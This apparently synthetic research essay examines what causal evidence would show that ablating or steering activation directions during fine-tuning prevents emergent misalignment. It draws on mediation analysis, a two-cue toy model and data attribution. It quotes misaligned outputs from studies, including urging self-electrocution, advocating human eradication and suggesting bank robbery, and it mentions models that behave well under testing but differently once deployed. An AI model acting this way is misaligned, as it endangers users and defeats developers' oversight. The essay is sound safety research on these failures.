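# What a causal justification of training-time activation interventions would require

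## Changing activations during fine-tuning, and the claim made for it

A training-time activation intervention is a way of controlling what a language model learns from new training data. The developer alters a chosen part of the model's internal computations during training, for instance by deleting the part that seems to represent malice, then uses the model without the alteration. The technique comes from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers have tried it on unwanted character traits such as sycophancy, and on emergent misalignment, a failure in which a model taught one narrow bad habit also misbehaves on unrelated questions. In several experiments the misbehaviour fell sharply or disappeared. It is harder to establish how the misbehaviour would have arisen without the intervention.

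### Weights, activations and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its weights are parameters that are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes from a particular input using those weights, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

In a transformer, the standard design, the computation runs through a stack of layers. Each token has its own running vector, the residual stream. Every component reads from that vector, computes something and adds the result back in, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes one layer as two such additions:

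x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward block processes each token separately. Each step only adds to the running sum, so a vector that a researcher inserts at one layer remains available to all later layers unless some component cancels it.

A direction is a vector v in this same space that researchers take to represent a concept or trait. If v has length 1, the dot product v·h gives how far an activation h extends along it. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, not as a universal law. So "the evil direction" is shorthand for a vector that tracks evil-sounding text when measured or produces it when manipulated.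 Whether the model contains any single thing that deserves the name is an open question in each case.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. For each example, a forward pass computes the activations and a prediction, and the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each activation or weight changed a little, and the optimizer uses it to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and learns only a correction BA to it, where B and A are thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. Many of the experiments use LoRA because it needs far fewer computing resources.

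Parts of fine-tuning are random, such as the order of the examples or the adapter's starting values. A random seed fixes those choices, and a different seed yields somewhat different weights from the same data, so two finished models can differ by chance alone. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, plotted three seeds for each fine-tuned model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used only one per model and dataset across a much larger grid, but gave each harmful run and its harmless counterpart the same seed.

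### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) describe the data in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. Each example pairs an ordinary programming request with code that contains a vulnerability, such as SQL injection or overly loose file permissions, and no comment admits the flaw. The narrow task was to write such code, but the fine-tuned model also showed unwanted generalization. It told users to electrocute themselves and advocated the eradication of humanity in response to prompts unrelated to programming.

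Reported rates of this misalignment vary widely across question sets, models and fine-tuning methods. Usually, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that by this kind of measure Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. Drake and Eberstadt cite about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. In their own experiments on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, they found 3.4% with low-rank LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning on identical data.

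In a control from the original work, Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely went away, which suggests that something about the intent the code implied mattered. Wang and colleagues got the same effect without code, using wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also depends on format. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote training examples without changing their content, for instance by turning a piece of bad medical advice into a coding exercise, and misalignment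 fell by 52.5% on average.

Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning on narrow data has such broad effects. Domingues and colleagues group the explanations by whether they appeal to a latent misaligned persona that fine-tuning strengthens, the intent or context that the data imply, or the training process itself. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a narrow solution exists, in which the model learns only the bad habit, but that the general solution reaches lower loss and is more robust to perturbation. This finding is useful whichever explanation is right, because an intervention that reduced those advantages might be enough to shift training towards the narrow solution.

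### Where the directions come from

The simplest method is a difference of means. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) follow a procedure that Chen and colleagues developed in 2025. They prompt a language model to answer a set of questions in an evil persona and then in the opposite one, and keep the responses that a judge model confirms fit the persona. They then run the model under study on both sets of responses, average its activations over the response tokens in each set, and subtract the opposite persona's average from the evil persona's to get a "persona vector". This method requires someone to name the trait in advance, but it doesn't require a misaligned model.

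A second method starts from a model that has already become misaligned through fine-tuning. The researcher runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, subtracts one model's activations from the other's, and uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the differences vary most. Someone then reads the passages that score high and low on each component and picks out the components that look like misalignment. These directions reflect changes that ordinary fine-tuning actually made, whereas a persona vector may not.

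Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that learn to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary, each with its own direction. Wang and colleagues trained one with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, added each to the activations to test its effect on the model's answers, and narrowed the set to ten. The strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

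These procedures can produce different vectors, and even one procedure can produce unrelated vectors from different training data. Li and colleagues compared difference-of-means directions from versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions from training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The term "the misalignment direction" is therefore ambiguous unless the training data is specified.

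### Two operations

Ablation removes an activation's component along v. For a v of length 1,

h′ = h − v(v·h).

With several directions at once, the researcher removes the whole subspace that they span. Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + εv.

A positive ε steers the model towards the trait and a negative ε steers it away. Steering vectors are often not normalised, so the same ε in two papers can mean interventions of quite different sizes.

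A two-dimensional example shows the difference between ablation and steering. Let v be (1, 0), and let two tokens have activations (3, 4) and (−1, 4). Ablation changes both to (0, 4), so no later layer can distinguish the tokens by their position along v. Steering with ε = 2 changes them to (5, 4) and (1, 4), which preserves the difference between them.

In training-time methods, the researcher applies one of these operations on every forward pass of fine-tuning and removes it before evaluation. Any lasting effect must therefore be in the weights, which differ because the model was trained with altered activations. In inference-time steering, by contrast, the developer trains the model normally and then modifies its activations whenever the model is in use.

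### Removing the concept, or supplying it

Concept ablation fine-tuning ablates chosen directions in a model's activations during training. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, the post that introduced the method, applies it to fine-tuning on insecure code, using directions from principal components and from sparse autoencoders. Some of the chosen directions respond to text about illegal activity, violence or secrets. Principal components worked better, reducing misalignment 18-fold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and 6-fold on Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. (The post's introduction gives a round figure of tenfold, which Drake and Eberstadt also cite for the Qwen model.) Both models could still write insecure code.

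To test whether their models had simply learned less, the inventors also trained ordinary models on fewer insecure examples. At the same level of skill in writing vulnerable code, the ablated models were much less misaligned than these ordinary models. Ablating directions chosen by hand also worked better than ablating random ones. Other tasks had a misleading cue, such as the link between gender and profession, in all of the training data. Ablating the relevant concepts raised accuracy on examples where the cue was reversed, in some cases from near 0% to near 100%. The method failed on one multiple-choice task that required telling two grammatical concepts apart, because the inventors struggled to isolate features for either concept.

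Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced with their persona vectors, adds the vector for an unwanted trait throughout fine-tuning to stop the model from acquiring that trait. Grant and colleagues did this with the evil vector while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on openly malicious advice. The model's score for evil reached 91.7 out of 100 without the vector and 33.3 with it. On milder data the scores were 34.3 and 1.3. Success varies a good deal, though. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports only partial suppression on three models even at the strongest setting tested, where the measure of sycophancy ranged from 27.9% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 76.4% on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

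The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard rationale, that the vector "relieves the model of the need to shift along that direction". If the added vector already supplies the malice in the training examples, building that malice into the weights would lower the loss very little. This explanation is probably too simple. At the strength that produced the 33.3 above, Grant and colleagues found that the vector raised the untrained model's loss on the malicious data from 3.70 to 3.97, whereas a vector that only supplied the malice should have lowered it.

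Researchers can prevent a trait either by removing its direction during training or by adding more of it. A commenter on the concept-ablation post raised this puzzle. Part of the answer may be that zero has no special meaning in the residual stream. Suppose that benign answers sit at −3 along v and malicious ones at −1. Ablation moves both to 0, which is further in the malicious direction than either, so it amounts to steering towards malice. The method's inventors replied that ablation also blocks gradients through the subspace, but when they tested the two effects separately, their two models gave different results. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect to prevention when Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from its misalignment direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, and the result held across three seeds.

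### From "it is gone" to "the direction would have carried it"

The usual inference looks most convincing in Nadaf's experiment. Nadaf extracted a persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, then ablated it on every forward pass while the model trained on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Ablating a random subspace of the same rank left them at 27.5%. Nadaf concludes that the subspace is necessary for the misalignment to form.

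The experiment compares finished models, but the conclusion is about how ordinary training produces one of them. That conclusion is a natural one and may be right, but other explanations would fit the same numbers. The ablation might have stopped the model from learning much from the bad data at all. The narrow behaviour did vanish too, with adherence to the bad advice in the data falling from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf cautions that this score comes from the same alignment scale as the main result and so is not independent evidence. Alternatively, the altered activations might have changed which errors training had to correct, regardless of what the direction would have done if left alone. A vector's label doesn't show how the intervention works either. When Tang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a hallucination vector during fine-tuning, the success rate of harmful requests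 on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination measure was still at 77.3%.

A developer who can measure the bad behaviour, and who cares only about the kinds of prompt already tested, can keep whatever method works without knowing why it works. For emergent misalignment, the inventors of concept ablation think that adding examples of good behaviour to the training data would probably work better than their method. They offer concept ablation for harder cases, such as a model that behaves well whenever developers test it and differently once in use. The developer then has no bad behaviour to measure before or after applying the method. The reason to trust the finished model would be that the undesired behaviour needed a certain direction and training could not use it. But training might have reached the same behaviour by another path, or left it in place behind some cue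 that the tests lack, as Domingues and colleagues note that some existing fixes do. In either case, the developer would see the same clean results and wrongly trust the model.

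## Stating which causal claim is being made

The sentence "this direction causes the misalignment" can mean at least three things. The prevention claim is that blocking the direction during training produces a better-behaved model. The expression claim is that a finished, misaligned model relies on the direction when it misbehaves. The formation claim is that ordinary training would have created the misbehaviour by teaching the model to use the direction, and that the model behaves well because the intervention stopped this. An experiment that settles one of these claims may not settle the others.

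### Three claims in one notation

Statisticians define the causal effect of a treatment on a patient as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome the patient would have with the treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it. These are called potential outcomes, and a doctor can observe only one of them. Researchers also use this notation in machine learning. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) defines the treatment as a whole stage of training, and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) defines it as training on a single piece of text. In both cases, the researcher observes one outcome for the finished model and has to estimate the other.

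For training-time interventions, let θ(d, z, s) be the weights that come out of training on data d with random seed s, where z is 1 if the intervention was active and 0 if it wasn't. Let Y(θ) be the behaviour of interest with the intervention switched off, such as the percentage of misaligned answers to a fixed set of questions. The prevention effect is

mean over s of [ Y(θ(d, 1, s)) − Y(θ(d, 0, s)) ].

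A negative estimate means less misbehaviour. The estimate for Nadaf's ablation of the persona subspace is −27.7 percentage points. This formula doesn't include a direction, so even a very large prevention effect is compatible with many mechanisms.

The expression claim concerns a single, fixed θ. To test it, a researcher compares the model's behaviour before and after removing the direction from its activations. Nadaf also ran this test, using the same subspace in a model that was already misaligned. Ablation removed 36.0% of the misalignment (95% interval 16.6% to 51.9%), compared with −1.6% for a random subspace. Nadaf takes this to mean that the subspace carries only about a third of the misalignment's expression once it has formed. The other two thirds might run through other routes, or ablation might be weaker on a finished model, and this measurement can't distinguish the two.

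The formation claim is harder to write down. Ordinary training passes through a sequence of weights θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_T. Let M_t stand for how much the model relies on the direction after step t. The formation claim is that the data increase M_t over the course of training, and that this increase produces the misbehaviour at the end. This claim is about θ(d, 0, s), the weights that the same training would have produced without the intervention. These weights are the learning counterfactual, and a developer who trained only with the intervention has never seen them.

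### A model with two cues

A model with two weights is enough to distinguish the claims. In this example only, s is the number the model has to predict, not the seed. The model receives two cues, x1 = 3s and x2 = s, and outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2. On the training data this equals (3w1 + w2)s, so any of the infinitely many weight pairs with 3w1 + w2 = 1 predicts perfectly.

Training that starts from (0, 0) finds the solution (0.3, 0.1). Because x1 is always three times x2, the gradient for w1 is always three times the gradient for w2, so the weights stay on the line through (0, 0) and (3, 1). More generally, gradient descent on a quadratic loss ends at the optimum nearest to its starting point, a fact that *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) uses for another purpose. When s = 1, x1 contributes 0.9 to the output and x2 contributes 0.1,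 so 90% of the output comes through x1.

Suppose a researcher retrains the model from zero weights with x1 ablated. The weight w1 receives no gradient and stays at 0, while w2 grows until it fits the target alone, so the trained weights are (0, 1). The researcher then removes the ablation and compares the two models.

| Model | Output on (3, 1) | Output on (3, 1) with x1 ablated after training | Output on (−3, 1) |
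|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, weights (0.3, 0.1) | 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Training with x1 ablated, weights (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | +1 |

In this example, the output on (3, 1) stands for the unwanted behaviour. The expression claim is true of the ordinary model, since x1 carries 90% of the behaviour, but the prevention claim is false, because the output is 1 whether or not the model is trained with x1. A researcher who had only the ordinary model might ablate x1, see the output fall to 0.1, and expect training without x1 to give a model with an output near 0.1, a tenth of the actual value.

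Ordinary training did produce the behaviour mostly by building up w1, so even the historical half of the formation claim is true here. But training could have produced the behaviour without x1, because x2 was available and could contribute just as much once x1 was removed.

The cues conflict on the input (−3, 1), which never occurs in training. The two models' outputs on this input have different signs. If the researcher had chosen that input's output as Y, the same pair of training runs would have shown a large effect instead of none. For a language model, nobody has a list of the inputs on which the cues conflict.

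### Direct and indirect effects

Expression and formation are both claims that an effect passes through something in between, which statisticians call a mediator. Mediation analysis is the study of such claims, mostly in medicine and social science. In its standard example, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. Part of the drug's total effect is then indirect, through the aspirin, and the rest is direct.

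Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that a randomized trial can't separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions, even if it is a crossover trial, where each patient gets the drug in one period and goes without it in another. They also showed that the most common method, statistical adjustment for the mediator, can give a biased answer. Likewise, training runs that vary only whether the intervention is on can identify only its total effect on behaviour.

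*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the definitions that most later work uses. Y(x, m) is the outcome under treatment x with the mediator set to m, M(x) is the value the mediator naturally takes under treatment x, and x* is no treatment.

- The controlled direct effect is Y(x, m) − Y(x*, m). Everyone takes the same chosen dose of aspirin, with or without the drug.
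- The natural direct effect is Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*)). Each patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect is Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)). Each patient goes without the drug but takes the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take.

The controlled direct effect can be positive when the natural direct effect is zero. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient would take no aspirin if untreated, and the drug does nothing without it. The controlled direct effect is positive when aspirin is fixed at any effective dose. Because of such interactions, the natural direct and indirect effects don't generally add up to the total effect, though they do in linear systems, including the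 two-cue model.

Natural effects are hard to estimate because they involve the term Y(x*, M(x)), the outcome a patient would have if untreated but with the aspirin intake they would have had under treatment. Naimi (2014) discusses such terms as "cross-world" counterfactuals, since a patient can't be both treated and untreated in the same world. To estimate natural effects from data, researchers need an assumption such as the sequential ignorability of Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*. It requires that treatment be as good as random among people with the same pre-treatment characteristics, and that the value of the mediator be as good as random among people who also received the same treatment.

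Randomizing the treatment guarantees only the first part of the assumption. Imai and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report on a Ku Klux Klan rally, framed either as a free-speech issue or as a threat to public order. The original researchers thought the framing changed tolerance for the Klan by changing how much students cared about public order. But they could randomize the news report, not the attitude, and a conservative student might care more about order and also be more sympathetic to the Klan. No experiment of this kind can test the assumption directly, so Imai and colleagues propose calculating how strong such a hidden influence would have to be to overturn the result.

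A confounder that the treatment causes is a bigger problem. Suppose the drug also disturbs sleep, and poor sleep makes people both take more aspirin and recover more slowly. Even with perfect measurements of sleep, a researcher can't identify the natural effects without a further assumption. Imai and colleagues call this an important limitation, because assuming that no such confounders exist isn't credible in many applied settings. They also assume that the outcome depends on the mediator's value and not on how it came about, so two aspirins have the same effect whether the patient took them for a headache or on a doctor's orders.

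### Inside a frozen network

Almost all of these difficulties go away when the "patient" is a prompt and the weights don't change. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied mediation analysis to gender bias in language models, mainly GPT-2. Given "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and that rise is the total effect of changing the word. To find how much of the effect passed through one neuron, the researchers could run the "man" prompt, record the neuron's value, and insert it while running the "nurse" prompt. The output is Y(x*, M(x)), the quantity that no clinical trial can observe.

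Vig and colleagues point out that the fundamental problem of causal inference doesn't arise here, because they can produce outputs for the same prompt under any intervention. The assumption of sequential ignorability is unnecessary, since the researcher sets both the treatment and the mediator rather than drawing inferences from how they happened to vary. How the mediator got its value doesn't matter either, because the later layers receive the same numbers whether the model computed them or a researcher set them.

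The treatment still causes confounders. Changing "nurse" to "man" alters thousands of other activations, and many of these feed into both the chosen neuron and the output. But the researcher can hold each of them fixed or let it change. Pearl gives an example of an effect along one path through a graph that researchers can't identify from data, even under otherwise favourable conditions. In a network, they can compute it by choosing which connections carry the old values and which carry the new ones.

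The expression claim is an indirect effect of this sort, with the model's activation along the direction as the mediator. Most tests of it are cruder than the one on GPT-2. A question that elicits a misaligned answer rarely has a matched question that doesn't, so researchers ablate the direction by setting the component along it to zero. This is a controlled comparison, and the component may never be zero in normal use. In the earlier illustration, benign answers were at −3 and malicious ones at −1, so a natural comparison would move a malicious activation to −3, whereas ablation would move it to 0. I would therefore be cautious about a figure like "36% of the expression" without knowing where the model's ordinary, well-behaved answers lie along the direction.

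### When the weights keep changing

The researcher still sets z during training, so the prevention effect needs none of this machinery. The formation claim does. Let "bad" be the insecure code and "good" the same code as material for a security course, and let M(bad) and M(good) be the whole course that the model's reliance on the direction takes over each training run. A natural version of the formation claim is then that

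Y(bad, M(bad)) − Y(bad, M(good))

is large and positive. In words, the bad data would have done much less harm if the model's reliance on the direction had developed as it does on the good data. Training-time ablation measures something else, namely Y(bad, 0), where the direction stays at zero throughout. The two agree if training on the good data would also have kept the direction at zero, or if the difference doesn't matter to the outcome. Neither is safe to assume.

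Researchers also have some choice over what counts as the mediator. Imai and colleagues illustrate this with a vaccine. A virologist would treat antibodies as the mediator of its effect on flu, while a social scientist might look at the consent form, which could scare parents out of a second dose. For a language model, M_t could be the average activation along the direction at step t, or it could be how much misbehaviour disappears when a researcher ablates the direction at that step. A model can have a large activation along a direction that nothing downstream uses, so the formation claim can be true under the first definition and false under the second.

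Even if everyone agrees on M, each training step changes many features of the model at once. Bad medical advice might teach a model to drop its caveats in the first hundred steps. Fewer caveats could change how strongly later gradients push on the persona direction, and could also make the final answers look worse to a judge, regardless of the persona. The sleep problem therefore comes up again at every step. Sometimes the natural direct effect isn't even well defined. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) gives an example in which it is ambiguous whether the direct effect starts before or after an intermediate variable. In training, nearly every learned feature is such a variable.

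The assumption that it doesn't matter how a mediator gets its value also fails. The forward pass uses the same value whether the weights produce an activation of zero along the direction or ablation code forces it to zero, but training proceeds differently. If the weights produce the zero, the next update can still change it. If ablation code forces it, the weights behind it get no learning signal through that direction, as happened to w1 in the two-cue model.

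A researcher could instead save checkpoints of an ordinary run and ablate the direction in each. Each checkpoint is a frozen network, so each ablation is a sound test of expression. But Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, argue that a series of such tests is only correlational evidence about learning. They studied how small transformers learn to find an earlier example in the prompt and copy its label. Measured at checkpoints, the copying part seemed to appear suddenly. When they supplied the matching part from the start of training, so that the model had only copying left to learn, it learned this smoothly. The sudden jump came from an interaction between the two parts, which measuring one part at each checkpoint didn't reveal.

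### Running the training twice

Researchers can't observe how a patient who took a drug would have done without it, but they can observe the learning counterfactual for a small model by training it twice. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, an ordinary training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. They could change one thing about the activations, retrain from the same random initialization, and compare the results.

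The comparison requires both runs to use the same data in the same order, the same starting weights (including a LoRA adapter's random initial values) and the same optimizer settings. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) follows this rule in a test on a Qwen3-8B model with a planted trigger, by removing the 500 training examples with the highest scores and retraining with the same seed and hyperparameters.

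Deciding when to stop is harder, because a researcher usually can't hold both the number of steps and the loss fixed. For example, in the two-cue model with a learning rate of 0.05 and s² averaging 1, ordinary training halves the remaining error at each step. With x1 ablated, the error shrinks by only 5% per step, since x2 is a weaker signal. After ten steps, the ordinary model outputs 0.999 when s = 1 and the ablated one outputs 0.40. A researcher who stopped there would report that ablation had removed 60% of the behaviour, although it had only slowed training. After about 135 steps, the ablated model reaches the loss the ordinary one had after ten, and the difference between their outputs at those points disappears.

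Matching on loss isn't neutral either, because one model has then had over thirteen times as many updates as the other. I think it is best to report both comparisons. The concept ablation paper does something similar when it compares models that are equally good at writing vulnerable code.

The starting point also matters. If the two-cue model starts from (0, 0.5) instead of zero, ordinary training ends at (0.15, 0.55), and x1 contributes only 45% of the output. On the conflicting input, this model outputs 0.1, while the model started from zero outputs −0.8, even though both fit the same training data perfectly.

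A version of this happens in real networks. Singh and colleagues took trained first layers from three seeds and froze each in turn inside a new network that started from one of those seeds. The new network learned much faster with the first layer from its own seed, even though all three layers came from models that solved the task. The layers had apparently learned equivalent computations in incompatible coordinates. The problem is probably milder in fine-tuning, where runs all start from the same pretrained weights, but researchers still need to check a direction from one run before ablating it in another.

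### One seed is one draw

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, suggest treating training as sampling from a probability distribution over weights. The data and the intervention determine the distribution, and the seed determines which weights are sampled. A pair of runs then gives only one sample from each of two distributions.

The noise from training seeds can be large. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) examines which cluster of training images mattered most for a given generated image. Across models retrained with different seeds, the top cluster was the same only 25% of the time, compared with 8.33% expected by chance. The study therefore averages the effect of removing a cluster over seeds before treating it as the true effect.

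Developers sometimes need to know more than the average. Suppose that ordinary training gives ten models with 3% misaligned answers each, while training with an intervention gives nine models with none and one with 30%. The means are equal, so the prevention effect is zero, but the second method has a one-in-ten chance of producing a much worse model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found this kind of pattern in a small regression problem. Removing one data point moved the average prediction most, but removing a different point changed the distribution of predictions most. The second removal shifted the mean only modestly but sharply increased the spread.

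A question about a training method also differs from a question about one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two by splitting the error of any prediction about retraining:

mean squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome across seeds.

A better predictor can shrink the first term but not the second. If a researcher fixes the data order, the initialization and every other source of randomness, the variance is zero, and the question of how this particular model would have turned out has a definite answer. For an activation intervention, that answer is Y(θ(d, 1, s)) − Y(θ(d, 0, s)) at a single s. Averaging this difference over many seeds gives the prevention effect. Giving both arms the same seeds doesn't change what this average estimates, and it makes the estimate less noisy only if runs that share a seed stay similar despite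 the intervention.

All of this assumes that someone can afford the second run. Fine-tuning is cheap enough that this is true for most of the experiments so far. But if a company applies an intervention during a single, very expensive training run, it gets θ(d, 1, s) for only one s. The learning counterfactual is still well defined, but nobody has observed it. The company could train smaller models both with and without the intervention and extrapolate. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) offers some support for this, since it finds that training data influence models consistently across scale, although it studies changes to the data and not to the activations. A large model may also have more alternative ways of producing the same behaviour than a small one, which would make the extrapolation fail.

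### The counterfactuals of data attribution

Researchers in data attribution study how a model would have behaved if some of its training examples had been missing. In the notation used here, they change d and leave z at 0, so they estimate Y(θ(d′, 0, s)), where d′ is the smaller dataset. This isn't the learning counterfactual of an activation intervention, but their work is relevant because they have already found how easily an estimate of one counterfactual can be mistaken for an estimate of another.

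The usual target is the leave-one-out effect, the change in behaviour after removing one example and retraining. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that computing it directly takes one retraining per example, which is infeasible for large language models, and that the result is highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining and can miss the effects of groups of examples. Influence functions are a shortcut. They approximate the change in the weights after removing one of N examples as

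(1/N) · H⁻¹ · g,

where g is the gradient of that example's loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. This needs no retraining, but the derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum that training has reached. Neural networks satisfy neither condition.

Bae and colleagues found that influence function estimates for neural networks often match leave-one-out retraining poorly. They traced the mismatch to five sources, three of which account for most of it. Influence functions in effect start from the trained weights instead of from scratch, they penalize moving far from those weights, and the calculation assumes that training is complete when it usually isn't. These three sources change which quantity is estimated and are not calculation errors. The estimates closely match roughly the effect of removing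 an example while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they were. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than what researchers thought they were estimating.

Continuing to train a finished model under an intervention doesn't show what the intervention would have done from the start. In the two-cue example, the ordinary model has weights w1 = 0.3 and w2 = 0.1. If the researcher continues training it with x1 ablated, w1 gets no gradient and stays at 0.3, while w2 rises to 1. When the researcher restores x1, the model's output on (3, 1) is 1.9, whereas training from scratch with x1 ablated gave 1.

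Better estimates are possible when the target is precise. Ilyas and Engstrom differentiated through the entire training run, with all randomness fixed, to get the exact influence function. They then removed random 1% subsets of the training data and compared the predicted losses with those of retrained models. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, while existing methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. The same method could in principle handle a steering vector, since the developer also sets its strength before training. But the method extrapolates from very small changes and works only when training responds smoothly to them. It might predict the effect of a weak push along a direction, but I'd trust it much less for complete ablation, which is a larger change.

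The evidence for most methods is more mixed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes conflicting benchmark results, with a plain keyword-matching method beating gradient-based methods on some tests and losing to them on others.

Another shortcut is to delete part of a finished model and treat the result as if it came from retraining. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) explains when this is legitimate. The designers have to split the model into components in advance and train each on its own subset of the data. Deleting every component trained on a given source then removes all of that source's influence. In an ordinary language model, every example can affect every weight, so ablating a direction after training is evidence about expression but can't replace a second training run.

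*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the formation claim. Influence functions usually estimate how training examples affect the loss on a test answer. This method instead ranks training examples by how much they raise the model's activation along a chosen direction, such as the evil persona vector. To check the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that mixed harmless examples with bad ones, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining substantially lowered the model's evil score on every dataset.

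This supports two causal links, from certain examples to higher activation along the direction and from the same examples to worse behaviour. The formation claim also needs a link from the direction to the behaviour during training, which the experiment doesn't test. The bad examples could raise the activation and cause the misbehaviour separately, in which case filtering the data would still work just as well, but blocking the direction would achieve nothing.

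## Comparing removal after training with removal throughout training

A researcher can ablate a direction at two different times: in a finished model, or throughout a new training run. In the earlier notation, the two reductions in misbehaviour are

after = Y(θ(d, 0, s)) − Y(θ(d, 0, s) with the direction ablated)

during = Y(θ(d, 0, s)) − Y(θ(d, 1, s)).

The "after" number tests the expression claim, and the "during" number is the prevention effect with its sign reversed. In the two-cue model, the two numbers were 0.9 and 0. Researchers found similar gaps in real networks years before the work on emergent misalignment.

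### Class selectivity in image classifiers

Many neurons in an image classifier respond much more to one class of image than to the others, and researchers have often cited this selectivity to explain how the networks work. To test whether networks need it, some researchers ablated selective neurons in trained networks, with conflicting results. In one study, ablation lowered accuracy on particular classes, but accuracy on other classes often rose enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

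Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that removing a neuron after training can't show whether the network had to learn a selective neuron in the first place, because the rest of the network developed around that neuron during training. Several neurons might also do the same job, in which case removing any one of them would have little effect.

They controlled selectivity during training instead. Their index for a neuron is

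(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. Leavitt and Morcos added the network's mean index to the loss with an adjustable weight, so that training could either reward selectivity or penalise it, and ran 20 seeds at each setting. On the image benchmark CIFAR10, they cut mean selectivity by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, at a cost of about 2% in accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Increasing it lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

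A penalty on selectivity in single neurons could have moved that selectivity into combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched for linear combinations with high selectivity and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations too. Ablating a direction while training a language model requires the same check, because the model might learn to encode the trait along a different direction.

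A penalty changes the loss, so it affects activations only indirectly. Most later attempts to manipulate learning worked the same way, including a 2023 study by Ranadive and colleagues on the role of class-selective neurons early in training.

### Induction heads, removed and supplied

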